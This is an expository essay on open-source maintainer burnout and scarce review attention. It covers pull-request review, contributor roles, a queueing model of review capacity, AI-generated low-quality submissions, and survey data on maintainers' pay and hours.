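# Maintainer burnout and the limits of review attention in open-source software

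## What maintainers do and where their time goes

Open-source software has source code that anyone may read, use, change and share. The Linux operating system and the Python programming language are open source, as are many small packages that other programs load to do one job, such as reading a date or opening an encrypted connection. *The Labor of Maintaining and Scaling Free and Open-Source Software Projects* (Geiger, Howard and Irani, 2021) cites a 2020 survey of 950 large companies in which 95% called open source important to their infrastructure strategy. Many projects keep their code on GitHub, a public hosting site where strangers can propose changes.

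A maintainer has the authority to accept or reject changes to a project and is responsible for its upkeep. A contributor is anyone who submits work to the project, usually without the right to accept it. Upkeep is ongoing because software that nobody updates eventually stops working. The systems around it change, people discover security holes, and new users have needs that its first author didn't.

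### The life of a pull request

Suppose a user wants a small library that reads dates to accept one more format. She copies the code, adds forty lines and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the project's code. A maintainer then reviews the change and either merges it into the official code or closes the request.

Automated tests usually run first, but they catch little beyond breakage that somebody has already written a test for. A maintainer then reads the forty lines, which takes a few minutes. Working out how the change affects the several thousand lines around it takes longer, and only a reviewer who knows that code can do it. A careful maintainer will also download the change and try it on awkward input, such as 29 February or a two-digit year.

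Code can pass all of this and still be wrong for the project. The new format might make "03/04" ambiguous, or the library might be meant to stay small and this is the tenth such request. A test suite can't settle most of what maintainers weigh at this stage. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) summarises earlier research on these factors: technical correctness, fit with the project's conventions, design and architecture, and the contributor's reputation, past dealings with the project and responsiveness during the review.

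Often the maintainer asks the contributor for changes and then reviews the revised version. This repeats until the maintainer merges it or one of them gives up. Rejecting a contribution also takes work, because the maintainer needs to word the reply carefully for someone who gave up their time to help.

After a maintainer merges a forty-line contribution, the contributor can leave, but the maintainer remains responsible for the code. The maintainer has to explain it to users who misread the documentation, repair it when a new version of the programming language breaks it, and keep it because other people's programs depend on it. Code that a contributor wrote in one evening can take a few hours of a maintainer's time every year for a decade.

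The merge rate, meaning the share of pull requests that a project accepts into its code, varies considerably with who submits them. *Maintenance and Support in Community-Driven Scientific Pipeline Ecosystems* (2026) covers 35,411 pull requests to nf-core, a community that builds data-analysis pipelines for scientists. The community merged 96.93% of the pull requests that humans wrote, half of them within about nine hours. Dependabot, a program that proposes updates to the outside packages a project uses, had a merge rate of 72.13%. For other bots the rate was 51.94%, with a median wait of almost five days. These times run from submission to merge, so they don't measure how long maintainers spent on review.

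nf-core is also not typical of every project. It had only 603 open pull requests, whereas *Growing Mathlib* (2025) reports about 1,500, and a steadily growing number, at Mathlib, a large shared library of computer-checked mathematics. Reviewers there often get to new submissions quickly, but the volume makes it hard to keep track of every one. The project therefore built a web page that sorts pull requests by status (waiting for review, waiting for the author, blocked by another pull request) and set up a triage team to watch it, making triage a separate job from review.

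A queue like this uses up review capacity, the hours per week that qualified people can give to judging incoming work. According to Raskin and colleagues, that capacity came under strain well before generative AI, when hosting sites made pull requests easy to send and the number of open ones grew.

### Issues and vulnerability reports

An issue is a fault report or request filed publicly with a project. It contains no code to review, but handling it still takes time. A maintainer has to work out whether the fault is real, whether it lies in this project or in another package, whether somebody has already reported it, and which version the reporter was running. Often the reporter has left out a necessary detail, so the maintainer has to ask for it and remember to come back when the answer arrives.

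Labels meant to speed up this sorting, which maintainers call triage, do not always help. *University Rents Enabling Corporate Innovation* (2025), a study of packages for the statistical language R, found that most issues with "bug" in the title were incorrectly labelled, so developers had to read many issues to find the real bug reports. One maintainer in the same study, looking for help, wrote, "I maintain too many packages".

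A good issue can save time later, since a reviewer who has read it already knows what a change is for. At nf-core, pull requests that linked to an issue were merged 96.71% of the time, more often than those that did not. But the rate for all human-written pull requests was almost the same, so the gap may come largely from bots rather than from the issues themselves. Bots probably seldom link to an issue, and their pull requests fail more often.

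A vulnerability report describes a fault that an attacker could exploit. It normally arrives by private email or through a closed form, so that attackers do not learn of the fault before users have a fix. Anyone can reproduce an ordinary issue or suggest a repair, but only the few people whom the project trusts with secrets can look at a vulnerability report. They cannot safely leave it unread, because it might be true. They try to reproduce the attack and decide whether it crosses a real security boundary. If it does, they write and test a fix privately, agree a date with the reporter, release the new version and publish a warning. If it does not, they have to explain why to someone who may well disagree. The confirmed rate, the share of vulnerability reports that turn out to describe a real vulnerability, therefore matters a great deal to the people who handle them.

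### From user to maintainer

Most people who depend on a project only use it. One-time contributors send a single change or report and do not return. Regular contributors come back, learn the code and get to know the people. Maintainers have the access to accept changes into the project.

Projects define roles differently. *Governance in Practice* (2026) examined how projects describe these roles in writing. Vitess, a database project, counts as contributors people who help new users, report bugs or provide graphics, as well as those who write code. The maintainers of marimo have "ultimate authority" over the project's direction, and their work may also include triaging issues, reviewing pull requests and maintaining the automated tests. Other projects split those duties among several roles.

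Researchers usually picture an open-source project as an onion, with a small core of developers at the centre and successive layers of less involved people around it. *Classifying Developers into Core and Peripheral* (2016) credits the model to Nakakoji and colleagues, who had eight roles, while *CROSS* (2024) describes a later version by Crowston and Howison with four. The claim that people move inwards is more interesting than the number of layers. *Unveiling Elite Developers' Activities in Open Source Projects* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2019) retells a case study by Ducheneaut in which a newcomer got to know the core team, progressed from simple to complicated tasks, won the experts' recognition and only then received administrative rights.

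The onion model describes a community well at any given moment, but few people follow it as a career path from the edge to the core. *CROSS* points to research on episodic volunteers, some of whom don't want to become regulars or rise in the hierarchy, and according to *Evolutionary Trends of Developer Coordination* (2015), the vast majority of open-source developers take part only occasionally and briefly. Turnover, the rate at which people leave a project and others replace them, is therefore very high at the edge and much lower in the core. A project can lose people at the edge every week without harm, but losses from the core are more serious. *Exploring the Impact of Socio-Technical Core-Periphery Structures in Open Source Software Development* (2010) relates the argument of Nakakoji and colleagues, about the image editor GIMP, that if no new members aspire to join the core, development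 stops on the day the existing core members leave.

Maintainers also spend time bringing new people into their projects. In the Linux Foundation's *Lessons from Maintainers of the World's Most Critical Software*, a maintainer of Storybook, a tool for building user interfaces, describes meeting more than 200 people in the project's first year. He estimates that nearly 20% of them, or around 40 people, later became repeat contributors, including many core contributors. This considerably reduced his coding load.

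### How few people carry the work

Most projects have very few core developers. In *Why We Engage in FLOSS* (2018), more than half of the projects studied had only one or two. The paper defines core developers as the most active developers who together made 80% of a project's commits (the saved changes that make up its history), excluding anyone who made less than 5% of the total.

For moment, a JavaScript library that handles dates, the 80% rule alone gave a core of 41 people, and the 5% cut removed 38 of them. Under such a cut, no project could have more than twenty core developers, however large it was. Still, each of the 38 was responsible for only a small part of the code, and probably none of them could have taken over the whole. The truck factor, the smallest number of departures that would leave nobody who knows most of the code, is a more direct measure of the risk that no one could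 take over. Older evidence also shows work concentrated among a few people. Wang and colleagues cite a study of the Apache community in which the top 15 of 388 contributors had made over 83% of the modification requests.

But commits only record who wrote the code, so a maintainer who spends the week reviewing other people's changes may hardly appear in them. Wang and colleagues tried to measure the work that commits miss. They collected 900,862 logged events from 20 large GitHub projects between 2015 and 2018, including the web library React and the machine-learning library TensorFlow, and identified the people with permission to change the code directly. They call these people elite developers, which is roughly what other writers mean by maintainers. The events fell into four groups, and the table shows the maintainers' part in each.

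| Kind of activity | Examples | Maintainers' share of all such events |
|---|---|---|
| Communicative | Comments on issues and code | 34% |
| Organisational | Assigning tasks and reviewers | 93% |
| Supportive | Labelling, documentation, managing releases | 64% |
| Coding | Commits and pull requests | 67% |

The 93% share of organisational events held by elite developers follows almost by definition, since most of these events require the permission that marks a person as elite. The breakdown of a maintainer's own activity is more informative. On average, 61% of it was supportive, 16% communicative and 3% organisational, which leaves about a fifth for code.

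That fifth was shrinking, as coding events per maintainer fell by an average of 1.63% a month, which compounds to about 45% over three years, while communicative and supportive work doubled. In TensorFlow, discussion and upkeep per maintainer kept rising even as the number of active maintainers grew from 29 to 270 in the period, while the code each one submitted levelled off.

The study counts events rather than hours, so a label that takes seconds to add counts the same as a commit that took two days. It also leaves out private messages and calls. The counts do show the direction of change, since only an odd shift in the length of the average task would reverse it, but they don't show that maintainers spend only a fifth of their *time* on code.

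Wang and colleagues also compared months within each project. When maintainers shifted ten percentage points of their activity from coding to discussion, the whole project had about 16 fewer commits that month. Some of this drop follows almost directly from maintainers coding less, since they write two thirds of the code, and the researchers claim only a correlation. However, projects fixed a larger share of their reported bugs in months with more supportive activity.

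### Hobby packages and foundation projects

All 20 of those projects were large, and companies sponsored 11 of them. The typical open-source package, unlike TensorFlow, was written by one person, often in spare time, who also reviews the pull requests, answers the issues, receives the vulnerability reports and publishes the releases. If that person is ill, the work is delayed. By contrast, some projects have a non-profit foundation that can raise money, employ some of the maintainers and assign triage, security and releases to separate people. Surveys can measure how many maintainers are paid and how much, but the two situations differ enough that a finding about one may not hold for the other.

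Geiger and colleagues interviewed 37 current or former maintainers and contributors in 2019 and 2020, from projects with a single developer to projects with hundreds of contributors. They chose interviewees for variety, so the interviews don't measure how common any experience is, but they do show how the job changes as a project grows. When a project has few users, a question from a stranger can be exciting because it shows that somebody cares. With millions of users, there are so many questions that maintainers have to invent rules and roles for handling them. If a project puts off this organising work, tasks accumulate until clearing them takes a massive effort, much of it invisible to users. Geiger and colleagues call this backlog "scalar debt".

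A project's resources do not necessarily grow with its importance. When the Heartbleed vulnerability came to light in 2014, the OpenSSL library handled encryption for two thirds of websites. Its maintainers had long struggled to find time and money for this critical infrastructure, and its staffing was much closer to that of a hobby project.

### What burnout means

Burnout has a narrower meaning in research than in everyday use, where it can just mean being fed up or tired. *Understanding the burnout experience* (Maslach and Leiter, 2016) defines it as a prolonged response to chronic interpersonal stressors on the job, with three dimensions: overwhelming exhaustion, cynicism and detachment from the work, and a sense of ineffectiveness. A maintainer who has been tired for a year, has come to resent the people who file issues, and no longer believes that answering them achieves anything shows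 all three. Being worn out after a big release and recovering within two weeks does not meet the definition.

The standard questionnaire, the Maslach Burnout Inventory, measures each dimension of burnout, while some others measure only exhaustion. A survey that just asks people whether they have felt burned out does neither, and its percentages cannot be compared with clinical-sounding figures from other professions.

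The World Health Organization's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) describes burnout as a syndrome resulting from chronic workplace stress "that has not been successfully managed", and lists nearly the same three dimensions. The organization's international classification of diseases includes burnout as an occupational phenomenon and expressly not as a medical condition. This definition is hardly independent of the Maslach inventory, since *Examining the evidence base for burnout* (Bianchi and Schonfeld, 2023) notes that their wording closely matches. Both definitions also include a cause, which is their weakest part. *Burnout* (Bianchi, Swingler and Schonfeld, 2024) reports from meta-analyses that job stressors predict burnout only weakly.

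The World Health Organization restricts the term "burnout" to the occupational context and says that it should not describe experiences in other areas of life. Whether unpaid open-source maintenance counts as an occupation is debatable, since the maintainer has no employer or contract and could in principle stop at any time. But the work has the features that matter to the definition, including steady demands from other people and a responsibility that is hard to give up. It seems reasonable to apply the term, though most burnout research studied employees, particularly in health care and other human services. Maslach and Leiter report that among these employees, cynicism was the dimension of burnout that best predicted who would leave.

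## The argument that attention, not the supply of contributors, limits output

For years, the best-known theory of open source suggested that an overworked project would benefit from more people. Eric Raymond's *Release Early, Release Often*, a chapter of *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, tries to explain why Linux succeeded. Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, treated his users as co-developers and released new versions often, in 1991 sometimes more than once a day. Older projects released every six months or less often, and a few people looked for bugs between releases. Raymond thought Torvalds's method was better because, if enough people look at each release, somebody will soon notice almost any problem, and somebody, not necessarily the same person, will find the fix obvious. He called this Linus's Law: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow."

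Adding developers to a project normally makes coordination harder, because the number of pairs who may have to coordinate grows roughly with the square of the team's size. Raymond argued that people looking for bugs hardly need to talk to each other, only to "some coordinating developer". A thousand of them form almost 500,000 pairs but have only a thousand links to the coordinator.

This is correct but incomplete, because all thousand links end at the same person. Raymond mentions that person in half a sentence and never asks how many reports one person can read. He does worry about burnout in the chapter, but only among users, who might tire of unstable releases.

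Raymond could skip the question because he expected the reports to be good. He thought contributors selected themselves, since few people with nothing to offer would care enough to use the software, learn how it works, look for a solution and produce a fix that at least appears reasonable. He also thought duplicate work was almost never a problem, since frequent releases spread each fix quickly. Both assumptions were sensible for Linux in the 1990s. Generative AI now lets someone skip the learning and still produce a fix that appears reasonable. Duplicates have also become a problem for Linux. Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) report in *AI Slop and the Software Commons* that different people ran the same AI tools on the kernel and reported the same bugs, which led Torvalds to call its security list "almost entirely unmanageable".

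### Free code and scarce attention

Nadia Eghbal, a researcher who later worked at GitHub, developed the best-known reply to Raymond in two steps. In *Roads and Bridges*, Eghbal (2016) described open-source code as digital infrastructure that unpaid volunteers maintain and that more and more developers use without helping. She thought money alone would not fix this because open source depends more on human resources than financial ones. But she also recommended expanding the pool of contributors, so she still shared some of Raymond's hope at that point.

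*Working in Public* (2020) argues that the flow of contributors has become part of the problem. Zhang's (2024) notes on the book cite its finding that nearly half of all contributors contributed only once, and that these one-time contributors together made less than 2% of commits. The book argues that maintainers have less trouble finding contributors than managing a stream of brief interactions with them, a job it compares to directing air traffic.

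The argument depends on an economic difference between finished code and the work of producing it. Finished code is what economists call a public good, because anyone can copy it without leaving less for others, but an hour that a maintainer spends answering one stranger can't be spent on anyone else. *Notes on Eghbal, Working in Public* (2020) quotes Eghbal's conclusion that producing open-source code works more like a commons, a shared resource that use can deplete, and that the resource is attention. A million extra downloads therefore do maintainers no harm. *Making is Show Business now* (2020) quotes her as saying that maintainers are overwhelmed by "excessive participation from users vying for a maintainer's attention".

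Eghbal locates the shortage of attention in stadiums, one of four types of project she describes in *Learning from Open Source Communities* (Chokshi and Eghbal, 2022), an interview from the book's launch. In a stadium, one or two developers have a very large audience, most of whom can't help with the work. A federation, such as Linux, has many users and many contributors. A club, such as a Python library for astrophysicists, has plenty of contributors but few other users. A toy has few of either. She says that clubs and federations have abundant attention, but the trouble on the kernel's security list suggests that federations can also run short, at least for work that only a few trusted people may do.

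Herbert Simon set out the general idea long before GitHub, in a 1971 essay that *Economics of Information Overload, Thoughts from Herb Simon* (2015) reprints at length. He observed that a world rich in rabbits is poor in lettuce, because rabbits eat it. Information similarly consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so a wealth of information creates "a poverty of attention". *Attention and Organizations*, Jonaityte and Warglien's survey of how organisations allocate attention, opens with the same line.

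Simon also drew two practical conclusions that fit open source well. The first was that the recipient bears most of the cost of information. He suggested that his friends work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including the time they spent reading it. The second was that a filter saves attention only if it takes in more information than it passes on. An automated test that stops broken code before anyone reads it meets this standard, but a bot that adds ten comments to every pull request probably doesn't.

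### Is it a tragedy of the commons?

Baltes and colleagues apply Garrett Hardin's "tragedy of the commons" to AI slop, meaning low-quality AI-generated submissions that take more effort to judge than they are worth. In Hardin's example, herders share a pasture. Each herder gains from adding another animal, while the harm from overgrazing falls on all of them, so everyone adds animals and the pasture fails. Baltes and colleagues treat reviewers' time and expertise as the pasture. A contributor gains a higher contribution count, or possibly a cash bounty, while a reviewer has to check the submission. Their earlier study, *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), analysed 1,154 posts in which developers discussed slop. One team reported 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. At half an hour per pull request, each reviewer would spend two and a half hours a day on reviews.

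The analogy is good but imperfect, because a herder who ruins the pasture loses his own grazing, while a one-time contributor loses nothing if the maintainers later burn out. In this respect slop is more like pollution, and Baltes and colleagues also use the economists' term for harm that falls on others, "externality".

Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and other shared resources that communities had kept healthy by making and enforcing their own rules. Baltes and colleagues apply her principles to software and propose, among other things, that contributors and reviewers decide together what evidence a contribution must include. In her interview with Chokshi, Eghbal is more doubtful, because Ostrom's communities have a clear membership and their members expect to stay, which is true of a club but not of a stadium. She seems right about one-time contributors, who will not be around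 to help write the rules, so maintainers and hosting sites will have to do it.

Ostrom also described resources that members could close to outsiders. Until recently, maintainers could hardly do this, because anyone with a GitHub account could send them a pull request. GitHub began giving them more control in 2026, so the openness that makes attention a commons is partly GitHub's design choice.

### The argument as arithmetic

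Commentators now often state that attention limits output without arguing for it. *respectful open source* (2026) calls maintainers' attention at least as scarce as money and describes unsolicited pull requests as withdrawals from a finite account. How much a pull request matters depends on how much attention is available, so the claim needs some numbers.

Let λ be the number of submissions that arrive each week, s the hours of review that each one takes, and H the review capacity in hours per week. The load on the reviewers is

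ρ = λs / H

When ρ is below 1, the reviewers can get through everything. When it is above 1 they can't, and the queue grows for as long as the load stays there. Let p be the share of submissions that are good enough to merge. Since the reviewers can handle at most H/s submissions a week, the number of merged changes per week is

p × min(λ, H/s)

Raymond describes the case where λ is smaller than H/s, so more contributors of the same quality mean more merged changes. Once λ exceeds H/s, the project is under an attention constraint, and extra submissions do not raise output because the reviewers have no hours left for them.

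A project that has 10 hours a week for review and spends half an hour on each submission can handle 20 submissions a week. These numbers are invented, only to show how the quantities interact.

| Submissions per week (λ) | Good ones among them | Load (ρ) | Merged per week | Mean time from arrival to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 0.8 | 8 | 0.25 weeks |
| 19.2 | 9.6 | 0.96 | 9.6 | 1.25 weeks |
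| 40 | 8 | 2.0 | 4 | grows without limit |

The times in the last column come from the simplest standard model of a queue, M/M/1. Submissions arrive at random, a single reviewer takes them in order, and the length of a review varies randomly around its average. The mean time in the system is then 1 / (H/s − λ), which gives 1/4 of a week in the first row and 1/0.8 in the second. A 20% rise in submissions lengthens the delay from under two days to nearly nine. A reviewer can't save idle hours from a quiet week for a busy one, and near full load there are few idle hours to absorb a burst. A project can therefore review submissions promptly for years and then become much slower after a modest increase.

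In the third row, 40 submissions arrive but still only 8 are good, so p has fallen from 0.5 to 0.2. The reviewers pick 20 at random and merge 4 on average. Output is half that of the first row, although the supply of good work is the same. The unread pile grows by 20 a week, and after a year it holds more than a thousand submissions, about 200 of them good.

The result depends little on the random order of review, since taking submissions in order of arrival also yields 4 merges a week. Reviewers could merge more if they could recognise good submissions in advance. They have some clues, such as the contributor's record, but if they rely on them heavily, good work by newcomers waits longest.

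The argument depends most on the assumption that a bad submission takes as long to review as a good one. In the example, the 8 good submissions need 4 hours, which leaves 6 hours for the 32 bad ones, or just over 11 minutes each. If the maintainer can dismiss a bad submission faster than that, she still merges all 8. Obviously bad submissions therefore take up her time without reducing output. Baltes and colleagues list "superficial competence" among the marks of slop, and this property does reduce output, because it pushes the time needed to review a bad submission towards 30 minutes.

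The model also treats reviewers as infallible and equally careful under any load. Real reviewers who hurry might well merge more than 4 changes a week, but they would miss defects in some of them.

Finally, treating H as fixed is reasonable over months, but less so over years. *Locating Community Smells in Software Development Processes Using Higher-Order Network Centralities* (2023) examined 20 years of one product's history and found only three or four people integrating changes at any time. Team members said that the role took several years of experience. But the team had no fixed limit in mind, and one member said that when the usual integrators are ill or on holiday, the next most experienced person gets the role, and so on "until it works". A project can therefore raise H quickly by lowering the bar for reviewers.

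### When a pull request is worth reviewing

Having time to review something doesn't make it worth reviewing. Eghbal calls a contribution "extractive", as *Notes on Working in Public* explains, when it is worth less to the project than what the maintainer could have done instead. The same idea gives a simple break-even condition. Let v be the number of maintainer hours that a merged change saves, because the maintainer doesn't have to write it herself. Reviewing an average submission costs s and saves p × v, so review pays for itself only if

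p × v > s

If a merged change saves two hours and a review takes half an hour, more than a quarter of submissions must be good for review to save more time than it takes. In the project with 16 submissions, the maintainer spends 8 hours on review and saves 16. With 40 submissions, she spends all 10 of her hours on review and saves only 8. She would get more done by ignoring the pull requests and writing five changes herself, one more than she now merges.

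AI can also upset this balance even if the quality of contributions doesn't drop. Suppose a coding tool lets the maintainer produce and check the same change in half an hour, so that v falls from 2 to 0.5. A good pull request then saves her only as much time as she spends reading it, so she breaks even only if every submission is good.

Faster review would have the opposite effect. If AI also cut s to a quarter of an hour, half of the submissions would have to be good instead of all of them. Baltes and colleagues doubt that this can help for long. They argue that as long as a human has to check some part of each contribution, total review time grows with the number of contributions, while generating one still takes little effort. That is true, but whether it matters depends on whether the time per review or the share of good submissions falls faster, which their argument alone doesn't establish.

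The value of v is hard to know. It is large when a contributor fixes a fault on hardware that no maintainer owns, but small and possibly negative when the project must maintain the new code for the next ten years. The condition also counts only maintainers' hours. A change that users badly want but no maintainer would ever have written saves none of those hours, yet the project may be right to accept it.

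### What studies of delay found before AI

*Wait For It*, by Yu, Wang and colleagues, gives an idea of what p used to be. In a sample of 103,284 pull requests sent to 40 busy GitHub projects up to January 2015, maintainers had merged 74% of the closed ones. At that rate, with half-hour reviews, a merged change needs to save only about 40 minutes to make up for the time spent on review. The 74% includes pull requests from the projects' core developers, so outsiders probably did somewhat worse. Even so, Raymond's filters seem to have worked well enough.

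The queueing argument predicts that a pull request waits longer when more of them are open, and this was true in this sample. The effect was weaker in larger teams, as expected if more reviewers share the load. But queue length had only a small effect, accounting for about 5% of the variation explained by the model that first included it. Since that model explained less than half of the total variation in delay, queue length accounted for roughly 2% of the total. The size of the change and the amount of discussion mattered far more.

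*Pull Request Latency Explained* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021), a larger study of 3.35 million pull requests from 11,230 projects, reports similar results. The figures below are again shares of explained variation, for factors known when the contributor submits the request.

| Factor | Share of explained variation in delay |
|---|---|
| Length of the description | 46.3% |
| Lines of code changed | 20.4% |
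| Contributor's earlier pull requests to the project | 8.9% |
| Availability of the two most active integrators | 6.7% |
| Number of open pull requests | 6.5% |

An integrator is someone who can merge changes, so the last two rows measure scarce attention most directly. Zhang and colleagues found that both factors mattered mainly when someone other than the contributor merged the change. Among pull requests without comments, the median delay was 30 minutes when contributors merged their own work and 311 minutes when someone else did.

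This seems to be weak support for the thesis, though stronger than the percentages suggest. Long descriptions and large changes probably mean long reviews, and in the formula for ρ, doubling s has the same effect as doubling λ. Queueing delay also stays nearly flat over most of the range and rises steeply only near capacity. If most of the 11,230 projects were well below capacity, a longer queue would have a small average effect even if it caused severe delays for the few at the limit. Yu and colleagues also left out pull requests that were still open and modelled only the delay of merged ones, so the data omit the submissions that an overloaded project never gets round to.

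Even so, these studies are not evidence for the thesis. The merged pull requests that Yu and colleagues modelled had a median wait of 16 minutes for a first comment and 11.2 hours for a decision, which doesn't suggest a system close to collapse. Zhang and colleagues found that, for pull requests with comments, the wait for the first response accounted for 58.7% of the variation their model explained. But that wait is part of the total delay, so some of the correlation is built in. Integrators may also leave the least interesting requests until last, so the finding doesn't prove that the queue causes the delay.

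Gousios and colleagues surveyed 749 integrators, who often had more than ten contributions in progress at once, according to *Work Practices and Challenges in Pull-Based Development*. Most of them decided what to merge by its quality and its fit with the project's objectives, according to the summary in *On the impact of pull request decisions*, and lack of time is not among the main criteria. Reviewer availability was one of only two reasons that at least 5% of them gave when invited to add their own reasons for slow decisions. In these years, scarce attention made some contributors wait, but there is little sign that it made maintainers reject good work.

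A stronger test would change how much work checking takes and observe the result. Projects did something close to this when they adopted continuous integration, software that automatically runs the tests on every proposed change. *Studying the impact of CI on pull request delivery time* cites a 2018 finding that only 51.3% of projects delivered merged pull requests to users faster after adopting it. Perhaps the tests were never the slow part, or perhaps more submissions arrived and used up the hours saved. Only the second explanation fits the attention argument neatly, and the percentage doesn't show which is right.

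Evidence on whether outside contributions raise a project's productivity is mostly indirect. In *The burden of an Open Source maintainer*, Jeff Geerling, who maintains over 200 projects, says he receives 50 to 100 emails about issues and pull requests on an average day and follows up on 5 to 10. In a month he merges 5 to 10 pull requests and makes around 166 commits himself. A pull request may contain several commits, but he almost certainly writes most of the code that his projects gain. By contrast, the Storybook maintainer's coding load fell considerably with the help of about 40 repeat contributors. Both accounts fit Eghbal's figures if the benefit comes mainly from the few contributors who return. Neither account compares similar projects with and without outside contributions, which would be necessary to show whether those contributions raise productivity.

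### Projects that receive almost nothing

Many maintainers would welcome more contributors. The projects Eghbal calls toys get hardly any attention, and even active projects may have little to review. Zhang and colleagues found that teams of up to four people had a median of 6 open pull requests, compared with 77 for teams of more than ten. Slop hasn't reached every project either. Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests that maintainers had flagged as slop, up to July 2026, and found them in 76. Half of these repositories had fewer than five, while two accounted for 42% of the flagged pull requests.

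The search looked for words such as "slop" in titles and labels, so it surely undercounts affected repositories by missing maintainers who close bad pull requests without comment. But even if the true number were ten times higher, more than 90% of repositories would still be unaffected.

The thesis therefore can't be a claim about open source in general. For a project with spare review hours, the formula gives output as p × λ, so more contributors would raise output. But a project with few submissions may still have no spare hours. If its only maintainer has one hour a week for review, two half-hour pull requests fill it. Issues, vulnerability reports and routine upkeep also take up the maintainer's evenings. To tell whether a project has reached its limit, one needs to know both the number of submissions and H, which is much harder to observe from outside than a list of pull requests.

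### Contributors as future maintainers

A more serious objection is that contributors later become maintainers. The model treats H as given, but over five or ten years H comes largely from people who once sent a first pull request. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) argues that when communities shut out outside contributors to survive a flood of AI contributions, they cut off their supply of new maintainers and slowly decline.

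The break-even condition can take this into account. Let r be the chance that a submission brings in someone who stays, and R the hours of maintenance that this person later gives. Review is then worthwhile if

p × v + r × R > s

In the flooded project, an average review takes half an hour and saves 0.4 hours, a loss of six minutes. If one submission in 500 brought in a person who later gave 50 hours, that would make up the loss. Fifty hours is not much for someone who becomes a maintainer, so even a very small r can justify a lot of review that seems to lose time. A maintainer who counts only this month's hours will turn away newcomers too early.

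A project that stays open to outsiders can still lose future maintainers if nobody has time to answer newcomers. With 40 submissions and 20 reviews a week, half of the good submissions get no reply, and Yu and colleagues cite earlier work in which unresponsive integrators discouraged contributors.

The value of r also depends on who the newcomers are. Eghbal found that many people who became active contributors had been helpful from the beginning, for instance by answering another user's question instead of demanding a fix. This suggests that a project could restrict pull requests and still find future maintainers elsewhere. Baltes and colleagues add that the supply of experienced reviewers depends on junior developers learning to find faults in code they did not write. Someone who forwards a tool's output without reading it gets no practice at this. On the other hand, a newcomer who uses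 AI to get past a confusing first week might stay for years. The older figures don't show which is more common. Storybook's 20%, for example, describes people the maintainer had met in person, and applying it to people who submit code they haven't read would be a wild guess.

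## What surveys show about pay, hours and thoughts of quitting

Outsiders can't easily tell how many hours maintainers have for review, so researchers have to ask them. The most widely quoted answers come from Tidelift, a company that sold businesses information about the open-source packages they used and paid some of the packages' maintainers. Tidelift surveyed maintainers in early 2021, late 2022 and mid-2024. Writers often date the second survey to 2023, when Tidelift published it.

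| | Early 2021 | Late 2022 | Mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 378 | 339 | 437 |
| Call themselves unpaid hobbyists | not asked | 60% | 60% |
| Report no income from maintenance | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| Maintain alone | – | 44% | about 48% |
| Have quit or considered quitting a project | 59% | 58% | 60% |
| Have quit one | – | 22% | 22% |
| Have only considered it | – | 36% | 38% |
| Tidelift partners among respondents | 27–32% | 30% | 30% |

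Respondents to all three surveys chose to take part. *Take the first global open source maintainer survey* was an open invitation to the first survey, written by Simmons for his employer, Tidelift. It offered custom-made shoes to maintainers who worked with Tidelift, or who applied and were accepted, and socks to everyone else. For the second, Tidelift (2023) recruited through its email lists and social media, then kept only respondents who maintained at least one project and had answered most of the questions. *Opinionated summary of Tidelift State of Open Source Maintainer report* quotes a figure of 437 respondents for the third survey, which also counts only those left after screening.

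Not everyone answered every question, and in late 2022 only 265 people answered the one about quitting. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the changes from 59% to 58% to 60% are too small to show a trend.

### Unpaid and nearly unpaid

The 60% figure comes from asking maintainers which of four descriptions fitted them best. In late 2022, 14% said they were unpaid hobbyists who did not want to be paid, and 46% said they were unpaid hobbyists who would appreciate being paid. Another 23% called themselves semi-professionals, who earn some income from maintenance, and 13% called themselves professionals, who earn most or all of their income from it. Grams reported almost identical shares for 2024 in *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work*, written for Tidelift.

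In answer to a separate question about the sources of their income from their projects, only 46% or 47% of maintainers said they had none. Both results can be right, because in late 2022, 20% of the self-described unpaid hobbyists also reported some income, presumably too little to change how they saw themselves. So 60% of respondents regard themselves as unpaid, but a little under half receive nothing.

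Most maintainers in the first survey earned little or nothing from maintenance. Grams (2021), in *Finding #2*, reports that half received less than $100 a year, including the 46% who received nothing. Another 26% earned more than $1,000, including 5% who earned more than $100,000. Everyone in that 5% had maintenance as an explicit part of their job.

Donations reach many maintainers but rarely amount to a salary. According to Help Net Security's *Open-source maintainers still work underfunded as sponsorship crosses $100 million* (2026), GitHub Sponsors, through which users and companies pay maintainers, has distributed over $100 million since 2019. It supports more than 70,000 maintainers and organisations, so the average is roughly $1,400 each over seven years. The money is surely spread unevenly, since at least one recipient, Caleb Porzio, could leave his job to work on his projects full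 time.

### How many hours that leaves

DEVOPSdigest's *It's Not Enough to Just Hope for Secure Open Source Software* reports that in the 2024 survey, 78% of unpaid maintainers worked ten hours a week or less on their projects, while 82% of professionals worked more than 20. Tidelift had found nearly the same pattern in late 2022 and took it as some of the clearest evidence yet that pay and working time go together. The link is partly a matter of definition, since someone who earns most of their income from maintenance usually does it as a job. The pattern doesn't show how many more hours a hobbyist would work for a modest payment.

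Maintainers in the first survey spent an average of 20% of their time reviewing contributions, dealing with issues and replying to users, according to Tidelift's *Survey Finds Many Open Source Maintainers Are Stressed Out and Underpaid* (2021). For a hobbyist with ten hours a week, that is two hours, enough for four half-hour reviews if nobody files an issue or asks a question. This estimate is rough because it applies an average for all maintainers to hobbyists, but it suggests that a few pull requests a week can use up a small project's review capacity.

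By 2024, security work had risen from 4% of maintainers' time to 11%, and new features from 25% to 35%. Grams warns in *Maintainers are spending 3 more time on security* that a change in the categories may explain part of the rise in security work. Unpaid maintainers spent 39% of their time on new features and paid ones 29%. All of these shares for new features are higher than the fifth of logged activity that Wang and colleagues found maintainers spending on code in 20 large projects. This may be because small projects probably have fewer people to answer, although hours and logged events are different measures.

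In late 2022, 44% of respondents had no co-maintainer. In 2024, about 48% had none, including 61% of unpaid maintainers and 26% of paid ones. Larger projects may attract both money and co-maintainers, so Grams doesn't claim that money brings in co-maintainers.

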